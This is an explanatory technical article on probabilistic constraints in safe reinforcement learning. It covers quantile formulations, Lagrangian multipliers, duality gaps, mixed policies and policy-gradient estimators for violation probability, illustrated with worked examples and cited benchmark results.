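# Probabilistic constraints in reinforcement learning: why policies end up safer than required, and what return that costs

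## What is a probabilistic constraint, and what does it mean to overshoot it?

In reinforcement learning, a probabilistic constraint (or chance constraint) requires that a bad outcome happen with at most a set probability. An engineer training a delivery robot might let it exceed a collision limit on at most one run in twenty, and want the most productive robot that meets this condition. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced chance-constrained programming in 1959, and planners have since applied it to factories, power grids and investment portfolios. In reinforcement learning, some training methods produce a robot that exceeds the limit much less often than the engineer allowed and gets less done as a result, while others produce one that exceeds it too often.

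### The learning problem

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each time step in a real or simulated environment, the agent observes the current state (for a robot, perhaps its position, its speed and the nearby obstacles), takes an action and receives a numerical reward. An episode is one run from start to finish, and its return is the total reward. The policy, π, is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. In most current work, π is a neural network whose parameters θ determine the probability of each action in each state. The policy and often the environment involve chance, so the return varies from one episode to the next. Training therefore aims to maximize the expected return, J(π).

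A policy gradient method raises J in many small steps. The agent first plays a batch of episodes with the current parameters. For each action in the batch, the method computes ∇ log π(a|s), the direction in which to move θ to make action a more probable in state s, and multiplies it by a score for how well the episode went from then on. The average of these products estimates the gradient of J. A step along this estimate shifts probability from actions with bad consequences to actions with good ones. The method needs only samples from the environment, not equations for it. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method used in several of the experiments below, also keeps each new policy close to the previous one.

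An agent trained only to maximise J can behave recklessly. One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something unsafe happens, but somebody has to choose the size of the penalty. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) points out that tuning the penalty may take too many resources, while a value fixed in advance may leave the policy unsafe or make learning intractable. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning therefore assign unsafe events a cost, separate from the reward, and the episode's total is the cumulative cost C. In the tasks that several groups have built on Safety Gym, a benchmark of simulated robots, the robot earns reward for approaching and reaching goals and incurs a cost of 1 for each time step on which it hits something. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and a typical cost limit d is 15.

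### From average cost to the probability of a bad episode

The standard framework for this is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function and the probabilities of moving from one state to another, where those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost function and a limit. In its usual form the problem is:

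maximise J(π) subject to E[C] ≤ d.

Here E[C] is the expected cumulative cost. (Many papers also multiply the reward and cost at step t by γᵗ, with a discount factor γ just under 1, so that later steps count for less.)

This form is popular largely because it is convenient. Expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected return, so the same gradient calculation works for both. When the transition probabilities are known, the problem reduces to a linear programme, as Lu and Yi (2026) explain in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*.

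A limit on the average cost does not usefully limit how often individual episodes exceed it. Suppose 99% of episodes have a cost of 1.01 times d and the remaining 1% have a cost of zero. The average is just under d, so the policy satisfies the constraint even though nearly every episode exceeds the limit. In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) make the same criticism of cumulative constraints in general, which can allow a safety violation in every episode as long as the total stays small enough.

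A probabilistic constraint replaces the average with the frequency of bad episodes:

maximise J(π) subject to P(C > d) ≤ ε.

The designer sets two numbers, the cost limit d and the allowed violation probability ε. The violation probability p is the true probability that an episode's cost exceeds d under the policy. The constraint holds when p ≤ ε.

*Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) uses a small driving example to show how the two constraints can lead to different choices. A car can take either of two paths to a goal, collecting cost along the way and earning a reward on arrival. Path 1 has a lower average cost than path 2 but a longer tail of high-cost trips. If a cost above 10 is a catastrophe, path 1 is the more dangerous choice, even though it looks better on average cost.

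Suppose path 1 has a cost of 4 on 90% of trips and 30 on the other 10%, for an average of 6.6, while path 2 always has a cost of 8. If the expected cost must be at most 7, only path 1 is allowed. If at most 5% of trips may have a cost above 10, only path 2 is allowed, because path 1 exceeds 10 on 10% of trips. Raising the expected-cost limit to 10, the catastrophe threshold, doesn't help, because it allows both paths and the choice between them then depends only on reward.

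The effect is also large in trained agents. Jung and colleagues ran PPO with an expected-cost constraint on three Safety Gym tasks, using ten random seeds. The average cost settled close to the limit of 15, but about 35% of episodes exceeded it. Li, Ruan and Geng (2024), in *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the comparison with five seeds and found that fewer than 70% of episodes stayed within the limit. Both groups took this baseline from the same code library and used closely related tasks, so their agreement is more a replication than an independent test. Still, a designer who wanted 90% of episodes within the limit would have fallen well short, even though the training curves showed that the constraint was satisfied.

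### The same constraint as a quantile

There is a second way to write the probabilistic constraint, and several algorithms work with it directly. The (1−ε)-quantile of C, which finance calls the Value-at-Risk, is the smallest cost level that at least a fraction 1−ε of episodes do not exceed:

q₁₋ε = inf { x : P(C ≤ x) ≥ 1−ε }.

The requirement P(C > d) ≤ ε holds exactly when q₁₋ε ≤ d. If at most a fraction ε of episodes exceed d, then at least 1−ε of them have C ≤ d. So d belongs to the set of levels x in the definition, and q₁₋ε, the smallest member of that set, is at most d. Conversely, if q₁₋ε ≤ d, then at least 1−ε of episodes have C ≤ q₁₋ε, because P(C ≤ x) is continuous from the right and so q₁₋ε itself belongs to the set. Those episodes also have C ≤ d, so at most a fraction ε exceed d.

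With ε = 0.1 and d = 15, an engineer could sort 1,000 test episodes from lowest to highest cost and check the 900th. If its cost is 15 or less, the sample meets the requirement.

The two forms admit exactly the same policies, but they measure the gap between a policy and the limit on different scales. The gap p − ε is a difference of probabilities and always lies between −1 and 1, whereas q₁₋ε − d is in units of cost and can be several times d for a bad policy. An algorithm whose updates depend on the size of the gap will therefore behave differently under each form.

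A probabilistic constraint counts whether an episode's cost exceeds the limit d, but not by how much. Episodes that cost 16 and 600 count the same if both exceed the limit. Jung and colleagues accept this because the right constraint depends on its purpose. A maker of self-driving cars wants to guarantee a limit on the probability of an accident, while an insurer setting premiums cares about the size of the losses and would prefer to constrain the Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction ε of episodes. Limiting CVaR to d also guarantees P(C > d) ≤ ε, but is stricter.

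The probabilistic form is also harder to optimise. Lu and Yi note that the set of policies satisfying it is generally nonconvex, and that the constraint depends on the whole episode, whereas an expected cost is a simple sum over steps. A robot that has already used 14 of its 15 units needs to be more careful than one in the same place that has used none, so Lu and Yi let the policy depend on the remaining budget as well as the current state. Once an episode has exceeded the limit, further costs in it don't affect the constraint, so a designer who cares what happens after the sixteenth collision has to specify that separately.

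### Staying in a safe set

A different requirement goes by the name of probabilistic constraint too. Chen and colleagues divide the states into safe and unsafe ones and ask that the agent stay among the safe ones for the entire episode with high probability:

P(state is safe at every step t = 0, …, T) ≥ 1−ε.

A robot that touches an obstacle for one step out of 1,000 fails this test for that episode. Under P(C > 15) ≤ ε, that step adds only 1 to C, and the episode counts as a violation only if C exceeds 15. A limit on total cost suits harm that accumulates, such as wear on a robot's joints, while the first test is better for a car near pedestrians, where a single collision is unacceptable. The two requirements coincide if each step in an unsafe state costs 1 and the limit d is zero, because then C > d exactly when the agent has left the safe set at some point.

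A limit on expected cost can replace the safe-set requirement, but it also rules out some policies that meet the requirement. Chen and colleagues limit the expected fraction of unsafe steps, which amounts to requiring that N, the number of unsafe steps per episode, have an expected value of at most ε. N is at least 1 in every episode that leaves the safe set, so the probability of leaving is at most the expected value of N, and any policy within the limit also meets the requirement. But a policy can meet the requirement and still exceed the limit. Suppose ε = 0.05 and a policy leaves the safe set in only 1% of episodes but then stays outside for 50 steps. Its violation probability is 0.01, which is within the requirement, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, ten times the limit. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on humanoid and aerial robots,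 also notes that with a suitable cost function the cumulative constraint implies the safe-set one but is not equivalent to it.

### A price on violation

Many of these methods enforce the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ ≥ 0 that acts as a price. With the quantile form of the constraint, the objective becomes

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (q₁₋ε(π) − d).

Each unit by which the quantile exceeds d now costs the agent λ units of return. This looks like the penalty that the designer was trying to avoid choosing, and with a fixed λ it would be. A large fixed value favours safety and a small one favours reward, and Chen and colleagues caution that in general no fixed value is guaranteed to give the solution of the original constrained problem. So training adjusts the price as it goes, in two alternating moves:

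1. Hold λ fixed and move the policy's parameters along the gradient of L.
2. Hold the policy fixed and set λ to max{0, λ + η(q₁₋ε − d)}, where η is a small step size.

If the quantile is 40, the limit is 15 and η is 0.01, the penalty weight rises by 0.25. If the quantile later drops to 12, the weight falls by 0.03. Taking the maximum with zero keeps the weight from becoming negative, which would reward the agent for unsafe behavior.

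The second move leaves λ unchanged in only two cases. Either λ is zero and the policy meets the constraint without any penalty, or the quantile equals d exactly. So when the constraint limits how much reward the agent can get, an ideal run ends with p equal to ε, the full risk allowance, if the cost is smoothly distributed. If a policy finishes with p well below ε while λ is still positive, the algorithm may have imposed a stricter constraint than the designer's, it may have misestimated the quantile, or training may have stopped while λ was still falling.

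The multiplier λ also adjusts late. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) observe in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the proofs of convergence rely on updating λ more slowly than the policy, so the agent may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes oscillations in training to this lag between the multiplier and the policy's rapidly changing safety.

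### Three meanings of "overshoot"

The word "overshoot" turns up for three different events in this field, and they do not even point in the same direction.

Stooke and colleagues use "cost overshoot" to mean that the policy's cost rises above its limit during training. During such an overshoot, the agent is temporarily *less* safe than it should be. In one of their Safety Gym runs, with a cost limit of 200, the cost and the multiplier λ oscillated throughout, a quarter of a cycle apart, because λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit and peaks only when the cost has come back down to it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, also describe "oscillations and overshoots", which they attribute to the Lagrangian method responding only after a violation.

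Li and colleagues use "overshoot" to describe λ itself. An untrained policy can have a quantile several times the limit, so λ rises sharply early in training and then falls slowly. While λ is too high, the policy is too cautious.

A finished policy can also be safer than required, which papers more often call over-conservative. On the simplest of their three tasks, Li and colleagues required 95% of episodes to stay within the limit. QCPO, the algorithm of Jung and colleagues, reached 97% with an average return of 2.1. Li and colleagues' own algorithm, TQPO, reached 95% with a return of 14.2. Some of the difference must come from how well the two algorithms learn the task, not just from QCPO's two percentage points of unused risk. When the requirement was only 90%, QCPO reached 92% and its return rose to 8.6, still far below TQPO's return under the stricter requirement.

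These events can cause one another. A burst of high cost raises λ, and if λ rises too far, the policy becomes over-cautious, and training may end with that policy. But a policy can also end up too safe without any oscillation, because the algorithm enforced a stricter constraint than required.

From here on, *overshooting the constraint*, or just *overshoot*, means ending with p well below ε. A period of excessive cost during training is a *cost spike*, and a multiplier that climbs too high is a *multiplier overshoot*.

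Researchers disagree about whether an overshoot in this sense is a fault. Tangri and Calliess count it as an achievement of their algorithm, Canary, that it "settles at the deepest safety level" of the methods they compare. Jung and colleagues take the opposite view, that meeting ε exactly lets the agent use its whole cost budget to get a higher return. Li and colleagues likewise score a safety probability as better the closer it is to the requested level. The second view seems right for a designer who chose ε with care, since anyone who wants a violation probability of 1% can ask for 1%. Accidental extra safety is harder to defend because its size depends on the algorithm and the task. An overshoot may not reduce return, however. If the policy with the highest return already has a violation probability p below ε, there is no return to recover. In other cases, the lost return depends on the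 return–violation frontier, which is the highest expected return achievable at each violation probability.

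## How much return does unused risk cost?

Let J*(ε) denote the return–violation frontier at risk level ε:

J*(ε) = max { J(π) : p(π) ≤ ε }.

Raising the risk limit ε can only add to the policies allowed, so the best achievable return, J*(ε), never falls. A policy that finishes training with risk p < ε can achieve a return of at most J*(p), so leaving the remaining risk unused lowers the best achievable return by J*(ε) − J*(p). J* depends on which types of policy are considered, because policies with memory or random choices may reach returns that simpler ones cannot. In a realistic task nobody knows J* at every risk level, but under some conditions the Lagrange multiplier gives its slope at ε.

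### The multiplier as a slope

To see why, put the price directly on the violation probability:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (p(π) − ε).

If λ is 100, each percentage point of violation probability costs one unit of return. (In the quantile form, the matching gap is d − q₁₋ε.)

Among policies that violate with probability x, the one with the highest return also has the highest L. Maximising L therefore comes down to choosing the x that maximises J*(x) − λx. Suppose J* is smooth and concave, meaning that each extra bit of risk buys less return than the one before. Then the best x is the one where the slope of J* equals λ. For the optimum to land on x = ε, λ has to equal the slope of J* at ε. Call this value λ*. A small overshoot then costs about

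J*(ε) − J*(p) ≈ λ*(ε − p).

Economists call such a multiplier a shadow price, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) applies the term to constrained MDPs. Chen and colleagues interpret the multiplier as a measure of how hard the constraint is to satisfy, and use it to bound the return lost to a stricter per-step constraint.

When the frontier is concave, the estimate is a lower bound on the lost return, because the curve is steeper at lower risk. For example, if J*(x) = 10 + 40√x and ε = 4%, the best compliant policy earns 18, and the slope there is 100. A policy that ends at 3.6% risk loses 0.41, close to the estimate of 0.40, but one that ends at 1% risk loses 4, against an estimate of 3.

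When the constraint doesn't limit the return, λ* is zero. If the best unconstrained policy violates in 2% of episodes and ε is 5%, the frontier is flat from 2% onwards, so using the other three percentage points of allowed risk doesn't increase return. Going below 2% may still reduce return, which an estimate based on λ* = 0 doesn't capture. The estimate can also fail where the frontier has a kink or a jump. The λ at the end of a training run may also differ from λ*, particularly if it was still changing when training stopped.

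### When the frontier is concave

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that, for limits on expected cost, the frontier is concave if the agent may use any stochastic policy. They describe each policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time it spends on each combination of state and action. Expected return and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares. For any two policies, there is a third whose shares are the average of theirs, so its return and cost are also the averages of theirs. The frontier therefore never falls below the straight line between two of its points.

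Concavity matters for Lagrangian methods because of the duality gap. For any λ ≥ 0, the maximum of L over all policies is at least J*(ε), because the penalty term never lowers L for a policy that satisfies the constraint. Each λ therefore gives an upper bound on J*(ε), and the duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these bounds and J*(ε). Paternain and colleagues show that the gap is zero when rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin. Fixed penalties then give the same frontier as limits do.

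The averaging step does not work for a violation probability. Suppose fast driving adds 0.02 to the cost at every step and slow driving adds nothing, in episodes of 1,000 steps with a cost limit of 15. An episode of only fast driving ends with a cost of 20, which violates the limit. If the agent tosses a fair coin before each episode to decide how to drive, half the episodes violate the limit. If it tosses the coin at every step, nearly every episode ends with a cost close to 10, and almost none violate it. The average cost is 10 either way. If fast driving adds 0.04 per step instead, tossing at every step gives costs close to 20 and almost every episode violates the limit, while tossing once per episode still leads to violations in half of them. The occupation measure does not determine p, because p also depends on how the cost is spread across episodes.

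Adding memory to the state fixes this problem. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) adds a variable that equals 1 only at the first unsafe step. Its expected sum over an episode is the probability of a violation, so the probabilistic constraint becomes an ordinary limit on an expected sum. For a limit on total cost, the running cost can serve as the extra variable, much as in the budget-tracking policies of Lu and Yi. If policies can depend on the extra variable and can also randomise, the averaging argument works again and the frontier is concave.

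Policies without this memory may face a gap. For policy classes that can represent any choice of action probabilities, Chen and colleagues bound this gap by roughly λ̂ε, where λ̂ is the multiplier of a stricter expected-cost problem. The bound shrinks as ε does, unless λ̂ grows just as quickly.

Allowing only deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state, can also make some combinations of costs unachievable. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) gives a tiny problem with two costs where, with a discount factor of 0.9, deterministic policies can achieve only (9, 0) and (0, 9). Flipping a fair coin at the first step makes (4.5, 4.5) achievable too. Deterministic policies do not always have this limitation. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that they have a zero gap under expected-cost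 constraints, given certain conditions on the problem.

### Two policies and a coin

Suppose training can produce only two policies. Policy A earns 5 and never violates. Policy B earns 15 and violates in 10% of episodes. The designer allows 5%, so only A complies. Their Lagrangians are

L(A, λ) = 5 + 0.05λ and L(B, λ) = 15 − 0.05λ.

Both values are 10 at λ = 100. B's value is higher for any smaller λ, and A's is higher for any larger λ. The lowest upper bound is 10 and the best compliant policy earns 5, so the duality gap is 5.

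If the agent instead flips a fair coin before each episode to choose A or B, it earns 10 on average and violates the constraint in exactly 5% of episodes. Always choosing A therefore loses 5 compared with the coin. The slope estimate gives the same answer, because mixtures of A and B lie on a straight line of slope 10/0.10 = 100, and 100 × 0.05 = 5. If the agent can't mix policies, though, the frontier at 5% is A's return, so choosing A loses nothing.

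Suppose a third policy lies in a dip, earning 9 and violating the constraint in exactly 5% of episodes. It meets the constraint and earns 4 more than A. But its Lagrangian is 9 for every λ, while the larger of A's and B's Lagrangians is always at least 10, so no fixed λ will select it.

Adjusting λ during training doesn't solve the problem either. While the agent uses B, violations exceed ε and λ rises past 100. The agent then switches to A, λ falls back below 100, and the agent returns to B. The average violation rate over the run is right, but the engineer who deploys the last policy gets either A or B. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (Arief, Akarma and Irfan, 2026) describes a warehouse robot with the same issue. The robot can cross a zone where people pick goods or take a detour, and its multiplier changes after every episode. Arief and colleagues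 note that their method meets the contact limit on average over time, without a guarantee for every policy. In a related problem, where the constraint must hold under the worst plausible transition probabilities, *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) proves that a gap can exist and finds the same abrupt switch at a single λ.

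### Flipping-based policies

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Chance Constrained Probability Measure Optimization*, asked whether a random decision can beat a fixed one under a chance constraint. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, studied the same question in reinforcement learning. They proved that, under continuity conditions, some optimal policy chooses between at most two actions in each state by flipping a biased coin. This is because, when actions are plotted by violation probability and return, the best mixture lies on the edge of the region that all mixtures fill, and any point on that edge lies on a segment between two of the original points.

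Their practical method mixes whole policies instead. An engineer trains several policies with different limits, estimates each one's return Jᵢ and violation probability pᵢ, and solves a linear programme for the weights wᵢ:

maximise Σ wᵢJᵢ subject to Σ wᵢpᵢ ≤ ε and Σ wᵢ = 1.

Some optimal solution uses at most two deterministic policies. If their violation probabilities satisfy p₁ < ε < p₂, the riskier policy gets weight (ε − p₁)/(p₂ − p₁), which is one half in the A/B example. The mixture is strictly better than any single deterministic policy wherever the frontier of deterministic policies is strictly convex, meaning that it lies below its chords.

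In one numerical example, an agent steers a point past dangerous regions to a goal while random disturbances push it off course. At a violation rate of 17%, the deterministic policy earned a mean reward of 0.87 and the flipping-based policy earned 1.83. The short route through the middle was too risky to take every time, so the deterministic policy always went around. The flipping-based policy sometimes went through the middle and offset the added risk by taking a more careful detour the rest of the time. Its advantage disappeared at a violation rate of about 22%, when the deterministic policy could also take the short route.

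The gain on Safety Gym is harder to interpret. Shen and colleagues mixed policies from two algorithms, CPO and PCPO, and raised the reward at some cost limits but not at others, in line with their theorem. But these runs limited expected cost, and the best reward achievable by any stochastic policy is a concave function of that limit, so mixing cannot improve on it. Mixing must therefore have helped because the policy class was limited or the training was imperfect. The method also requires training a set of policies first, and the engineer cannot tell beforehand whether mixing them will raise the reward.

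The published implementation also doesn't match the linear programme. The programme averages the violation probabilities of whole policies, which is correct if the agent draws one policy per episode, but the implementation draws again at every step. As the driving example showed, this can make the violation probability far higher or lower than the average.

*Safe to Stop?* (2026), which studies agents that make clinical diagnoses, avoids this by drawing one policy from a mixture at the start of each episode and keeping it throughout. The mixture needs at most three policies because it has to meet two targets, for diagnostic error and coverage. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves more generally that, in a certain class of problems, a mixture of k + 1 deterministic policies can match any policy on k measures of performance. *Safe to Stop?* also notes that once the weights are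 frozen, an engineer can test the mixture as if it were a single policy.

### The objection to the coin

In the A/B example, half the episodes use B, which carries a 10% risk, twice the limit. The operator knows which episodes these are before they start, so a passenger who boards after the coin toss might reasonably object to that risk.

A violation probability can also average over conditions such as weather. A car that violates the limit on 1% of dry days and 21% of wet days, with one day in five wet, has an overall violation probability of 5%. The difference is that the operator chose to use the coin, while the weather was outside anyone's control. If ε is a target for the accident rate of a fleet, the mixture satisfies it and the extra return is real. But if ε is a guarantee for every trip, each policy in the mixture has to meet it separately. Only A does, so the extra 5 units of return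 are not available under that constraint.

Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, describe a worse version of the problem. In their smallest example, an agent can pay nothing and fail for certain, or pay 1 for an attempt that succeeds half the time. If the required success rate is 25%, the only optimal policy is to choose between the two with equal probability, so the agent fails on purpose half the time to save money. A simulated delivery robot that had to arrive safely with probability 0.6 behaved similarly, occasionally giving up to save energy. Their remedy is to minimise only the energy used on safe runs, which cut the average energy used in successful deliveries from 21.8 to 19.7 over 1,000 simulations, though failed runs may now use more. This removes the incentive to fail deliberately, but still lets an operator mix a cautious policy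 with a risky one.

### Unused risk or poor training

A policy can also earn too little for the risk it takes. The total shortfall has two parts:

J*(ε) − J(π) = [J*(ε) − J*(p)] + [J*(p) − J(π)].

The first bracket is the return lost to unused risk. The second is the extra return that a better policy could achieve at the same violation probability, and it can be large even when p equals ε.

Theoretical guarantees on return may not account for the return lost to a safety margin. Lu and Yi prove that their model-based algorithm finds a compliant policy whose return is close to that of the best policy with a safety margin ρ below the limit ε. Their guarantee doesn't include the return lost to the margin itself, which is roughly J*(ε) − J*(ε − ρ).

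Experiments rarely separate the two parts, but comparing algorithms can give a lower bound on the second. In Li and colleagues' results, QCPO's looser run violated more often than TQPO's stricter run, yet its return was 5.6 lower. QCPO's return was therefore at least 5.6 below the frontier at its own violation probability, and unused risk cannot explain that shortfall.

QCPO's stricter run earned a return of 2.1 with about a 3% chance of exceeding the limit, which is 12.1 less than TQPO earned with about a 5% chance. Suppose a robot that stands still earns nothing and never exceeds the limit. Using TQPO's policy in 60% of episodes and standing still in the rest would earn about 8.5, also with about a 3% chance of exceeding the limit. If such mixtures are allowed, QCPO's return was at least 6.4 below the best achievable at its level of risk, so poor optimisation accounts for more than half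 of the 12.1 difference.

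## How can a policy gradient act on a violation probability?

When a policy gradient method limits expected cost, it can attribute a collision at step 300 to the actions before it and ignore the rest of the episode. It can't do this for a violation, which depends on the episode's total cost. With a limit of 15, the sixteenth collision causes a violation only because fifteen others came before it. Differentiating with respect to the cost doesn't help either, because the indicator I(C > d), which is 1 if the total cost C exceeds the limit d and 0 otherwise, is flat everywhere except for a jump at d. The solution is to differentiate the probabilities of the episodes instead of the indicator.

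### The gradient of a probability

A policy with parameters θ produces the trajectory τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) with probability

P_θ(τ) = μ(s₀) ∏ₜ π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ),

where μ is the distribution of starting states. The violation probability is the total probability of the trajectories that exceed the limit:

p(θ) = Σ_τ P_θ(τ) I(C(τ) > d).

The cost of a given trajectory doesn't depend on θ, so a change in θ affects only P_θ(τ). The gradient of a positive function equals the function times the gradient of its logarithm. Here the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy terms in that sum depend on θ. Therefore

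∇p = E[ I(C > d) Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) ].

To estimate ∇p, the method sums the score, ∇log π, over all actions in the violating episodes and divides by the total number of episodes, violating or not. A step against this gradient makes the actions in the violating episodes less likely.

Suppose a car makes one decision per trip. It drives fast with probability x = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and 20% of fast trips but no slow ones exceed the limit. The violation probability is then p = 0.2x, and its derivative with respect to θ is 0.2x(1 − x), which is 0.05 at x = 0.5. At that x, the score is 0.5 for driving fast and −0.5 for driving slowly. One trip in ten is a violation, with a score of 0.5, and the other trips contribute zero, so the estimate also averages 0.05.

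The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the scores in that state average to zero. Adding a constant to the indicator therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged, although it can greatly change the noise in the estimate. The method can also drop the scores of actions taken after the cost has passed d, because those actions can no longer affect the outcome and their scores contribute nothing on average.

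Dropping them amounts to giving the agent a cost of 1 at the step where C first passes d, and 0 at every other step. This *indicator cost* works like the earlier variable that marked the first unsafe step, so an algorithm built for expected costs can use it with a limit of ε. However, discounting the indicator cost almost removes late violations from the constraint. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts as only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007.

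### What the policy has to remember

The formula for ∇p holds for any differentiable policy, even one that does not depend on the cost accumulated so far. Tracking that cost allows better policies, and it also matters for any method that uses a critic, a learned estimate of what will follow a given state and action.

Suppose a robot passes through the same doorway in every episode. It goes on to violate the limit 2% of the time if it arrives with most of its budget left, and 40% of the time if it arrives with little left. If the two cases are equally common, a critic that receives only the robot's position will learn to predict 21%, which is wrong in both cases.

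Lu and Yi prove that three pieces of information are enough to determine the chance of a later violation: the state s, the remaining budget b and the time step h. For a policy that chooses action a from these three, the probability q of a violation by the final step satisfies

q(s, b, h) = Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) q(s′, b − w, h + 1),

where w is the budget that the action uses up. At the final step, q is 1 if the budget has run out and 0 otherwise. Time matters in their problem partly because they discount costs, so the same overload uses less of the budget later on.

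To keep the number of budget levels finite, Lu and Yi round the initial budget down and each cost up. One of their experiments controls a battery in a simulated power grid, with a limit of 0.30 on the cost of overloaded lines. They track 48 steps and a budget of 196 units, each worth 0.0015, and set aside 0.005 for costs after step 48. Any episode that exceeds the true limit still counts as a violation after rounding, but an episode within the limit can count as one too. By their worst-case bound, this could happen at a true cost as low as about 0.22. Rounding can therefore make a policy somewhat safer than required even if the optimiser works perfectly.

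The safe-set constraint needs less memory. The agent only has to track whether it has already left the set, and also the time if the episode has a fixed length.

The best policy is still hard to find when the agent tracks its budget. Lu and Yi show that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even when the transitions are known and deterministic. Their proof encodes the knapsack problem, in which someone chooses the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. At each step the agent takes or skips one item, with the item's value as the reward and its weight as the cost. Policy gradients avoid this search, but in general they find only a local optimum.

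### Safe Policy Gradients

In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2005), Peter Geibel and Fritz Wysotzki defined risk as the probability of entering an error state and used an indicator cost to write it as a cumulative cost. Their algorithm, a heuristic for deterministic policies, optimised a weighted sum of value and risk, adjusting the weight to bring the risk below a threshold. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2017), Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues derived policy gradient and actor-critic algorithms for limits on either the probability of a high total cost or CVaR. Li and colleagues object that the trajectory-based version of this method uses data poorly because it updates the policy only once per batch of episodes.

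Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derived the gradient for the safe-set constraint. Let G be 1 if every state in the episode is safe and 0 otherwise. Their result is

∇P(safe) = E[ G Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) ].

The proof applies the product rule at the first step to separate the effect of the first action from that of all later ones, then repeats this to the end of the episode. To their knowledge, this was the first explicit gradient for such a constraint. It is also the ordinary policy gradient for an agent whose only reward is 1 for a fully safe episode, so the application is more novel than the mathematics.

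Chen and colleagues (2023) call this estimator SPG-REINFORCE, after REINFORCE, an early policy gradient algorithm. Its drawback is that an episode with even one unsafe step contributes nothing to the estimate. When violations are rare, the estimator therefore uses the many safe episodes and discards the few that show what went wrong.

In the driving example at x = 0.5, a single trip's contribution to the gradient estimate has a variance of 0.2225 if the estimate counts safe trips and 0.0225 if it counts violations. Counting safe trips therefore takes about ten times as many trips for the same accuracy, and the disadvantage grows as violations become rarer.

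SPG-Actor-Critic replaces the outcome of the episode with a forecast:

∇P(safe) = E[ Σₜ Gₜᶜ Q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇log π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) ].

Here Gₜᶜ is 1 if all states up to step t are safe, and Q is the probability of staying safe from step t + 1 to the end. If an episode first becomes unsafe at step 600, its first 600 actions still contribute to the estimate. Using Q instead of the observed outcome also removes the randomness of later steps from the estimate.

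Chen and colleagues prove that this substitution lowers the variance of the factors that multiply the scores, summed over the episode. Their proof leaves out the scores, and they describe the claim about the full gradient as an intuition. In the driving example, where Q is 0.8 for fast trips and 1 for slow ones, the variance of the multiplying factor falls from 0.09 to 0.01, but the variance of the gradient estimate falls only from 0.2225 to 0.2025. Subtracting the average safety, 0.9, from Q makes every trip's contribution −0.05, which removes the variance. Much of a critic's benefit may therefore depend on also subtracting such a baseline, which the formula above does not do.

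The result also assumes that the critic is exact. In their navigation task, a simulated agent crosses a map with five obstacles, and the critic is an S-shaped function of the agent's distance to the nearest obstacle, with two learned parameters. The distance has to be measured after the move, because if the critic's output didn't depend on the action, its contribution to the gradient would average to zero, just as the scores do.

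With a required safety of 95%, SPG-REINFORCE and SPG-Actor-Critic both brought the running average of safety close to the target over 250,000 episodes and reached about the same return. SPG-Actor-Critic converged faster and varied less across five runs, but its multiplier λ settled near 10, while that of SPG-REINFORCE settled near 20. Two unbiased methods that reach the same optimum should agree on λ, because it measures how much return is lost per unit of added safety at that optimum. The difference suggests that the simple critic overestimates the safety gradient, or that the methods found different policies.

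Chen and colleagues then moved to harder tasks. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft has to land while keeping its speed below 0.9 at every step, again with a required safety of 95%. They also trained robots on two Safety Gym tasks. The results, with standard deviations where they report them, were:

| Method | Lunar Lander: safe landings | PointGoal1: return; safety | CarGoal1: return; safety |
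|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 84.3% | 14.8 ± 5.2; 80.6% ± 14.0 | 17.7 ± 2.9; 79.9% ± 39.9 |
| Limit on cumulative cost | 89.0% | 5.6 ± 5.9; 89.4% ± 14.4 | 7.9 ± 7.4; 89.4% ± 29.8 |
| SPG-REINFORCE | 93.3% | – | – |
| SPG-Actor-Critic | 95.3% | 6.8 ± 6.1; 94.3% ± 5.3 | 14.6 ± 2.3; 99.1% ± 2.0 |

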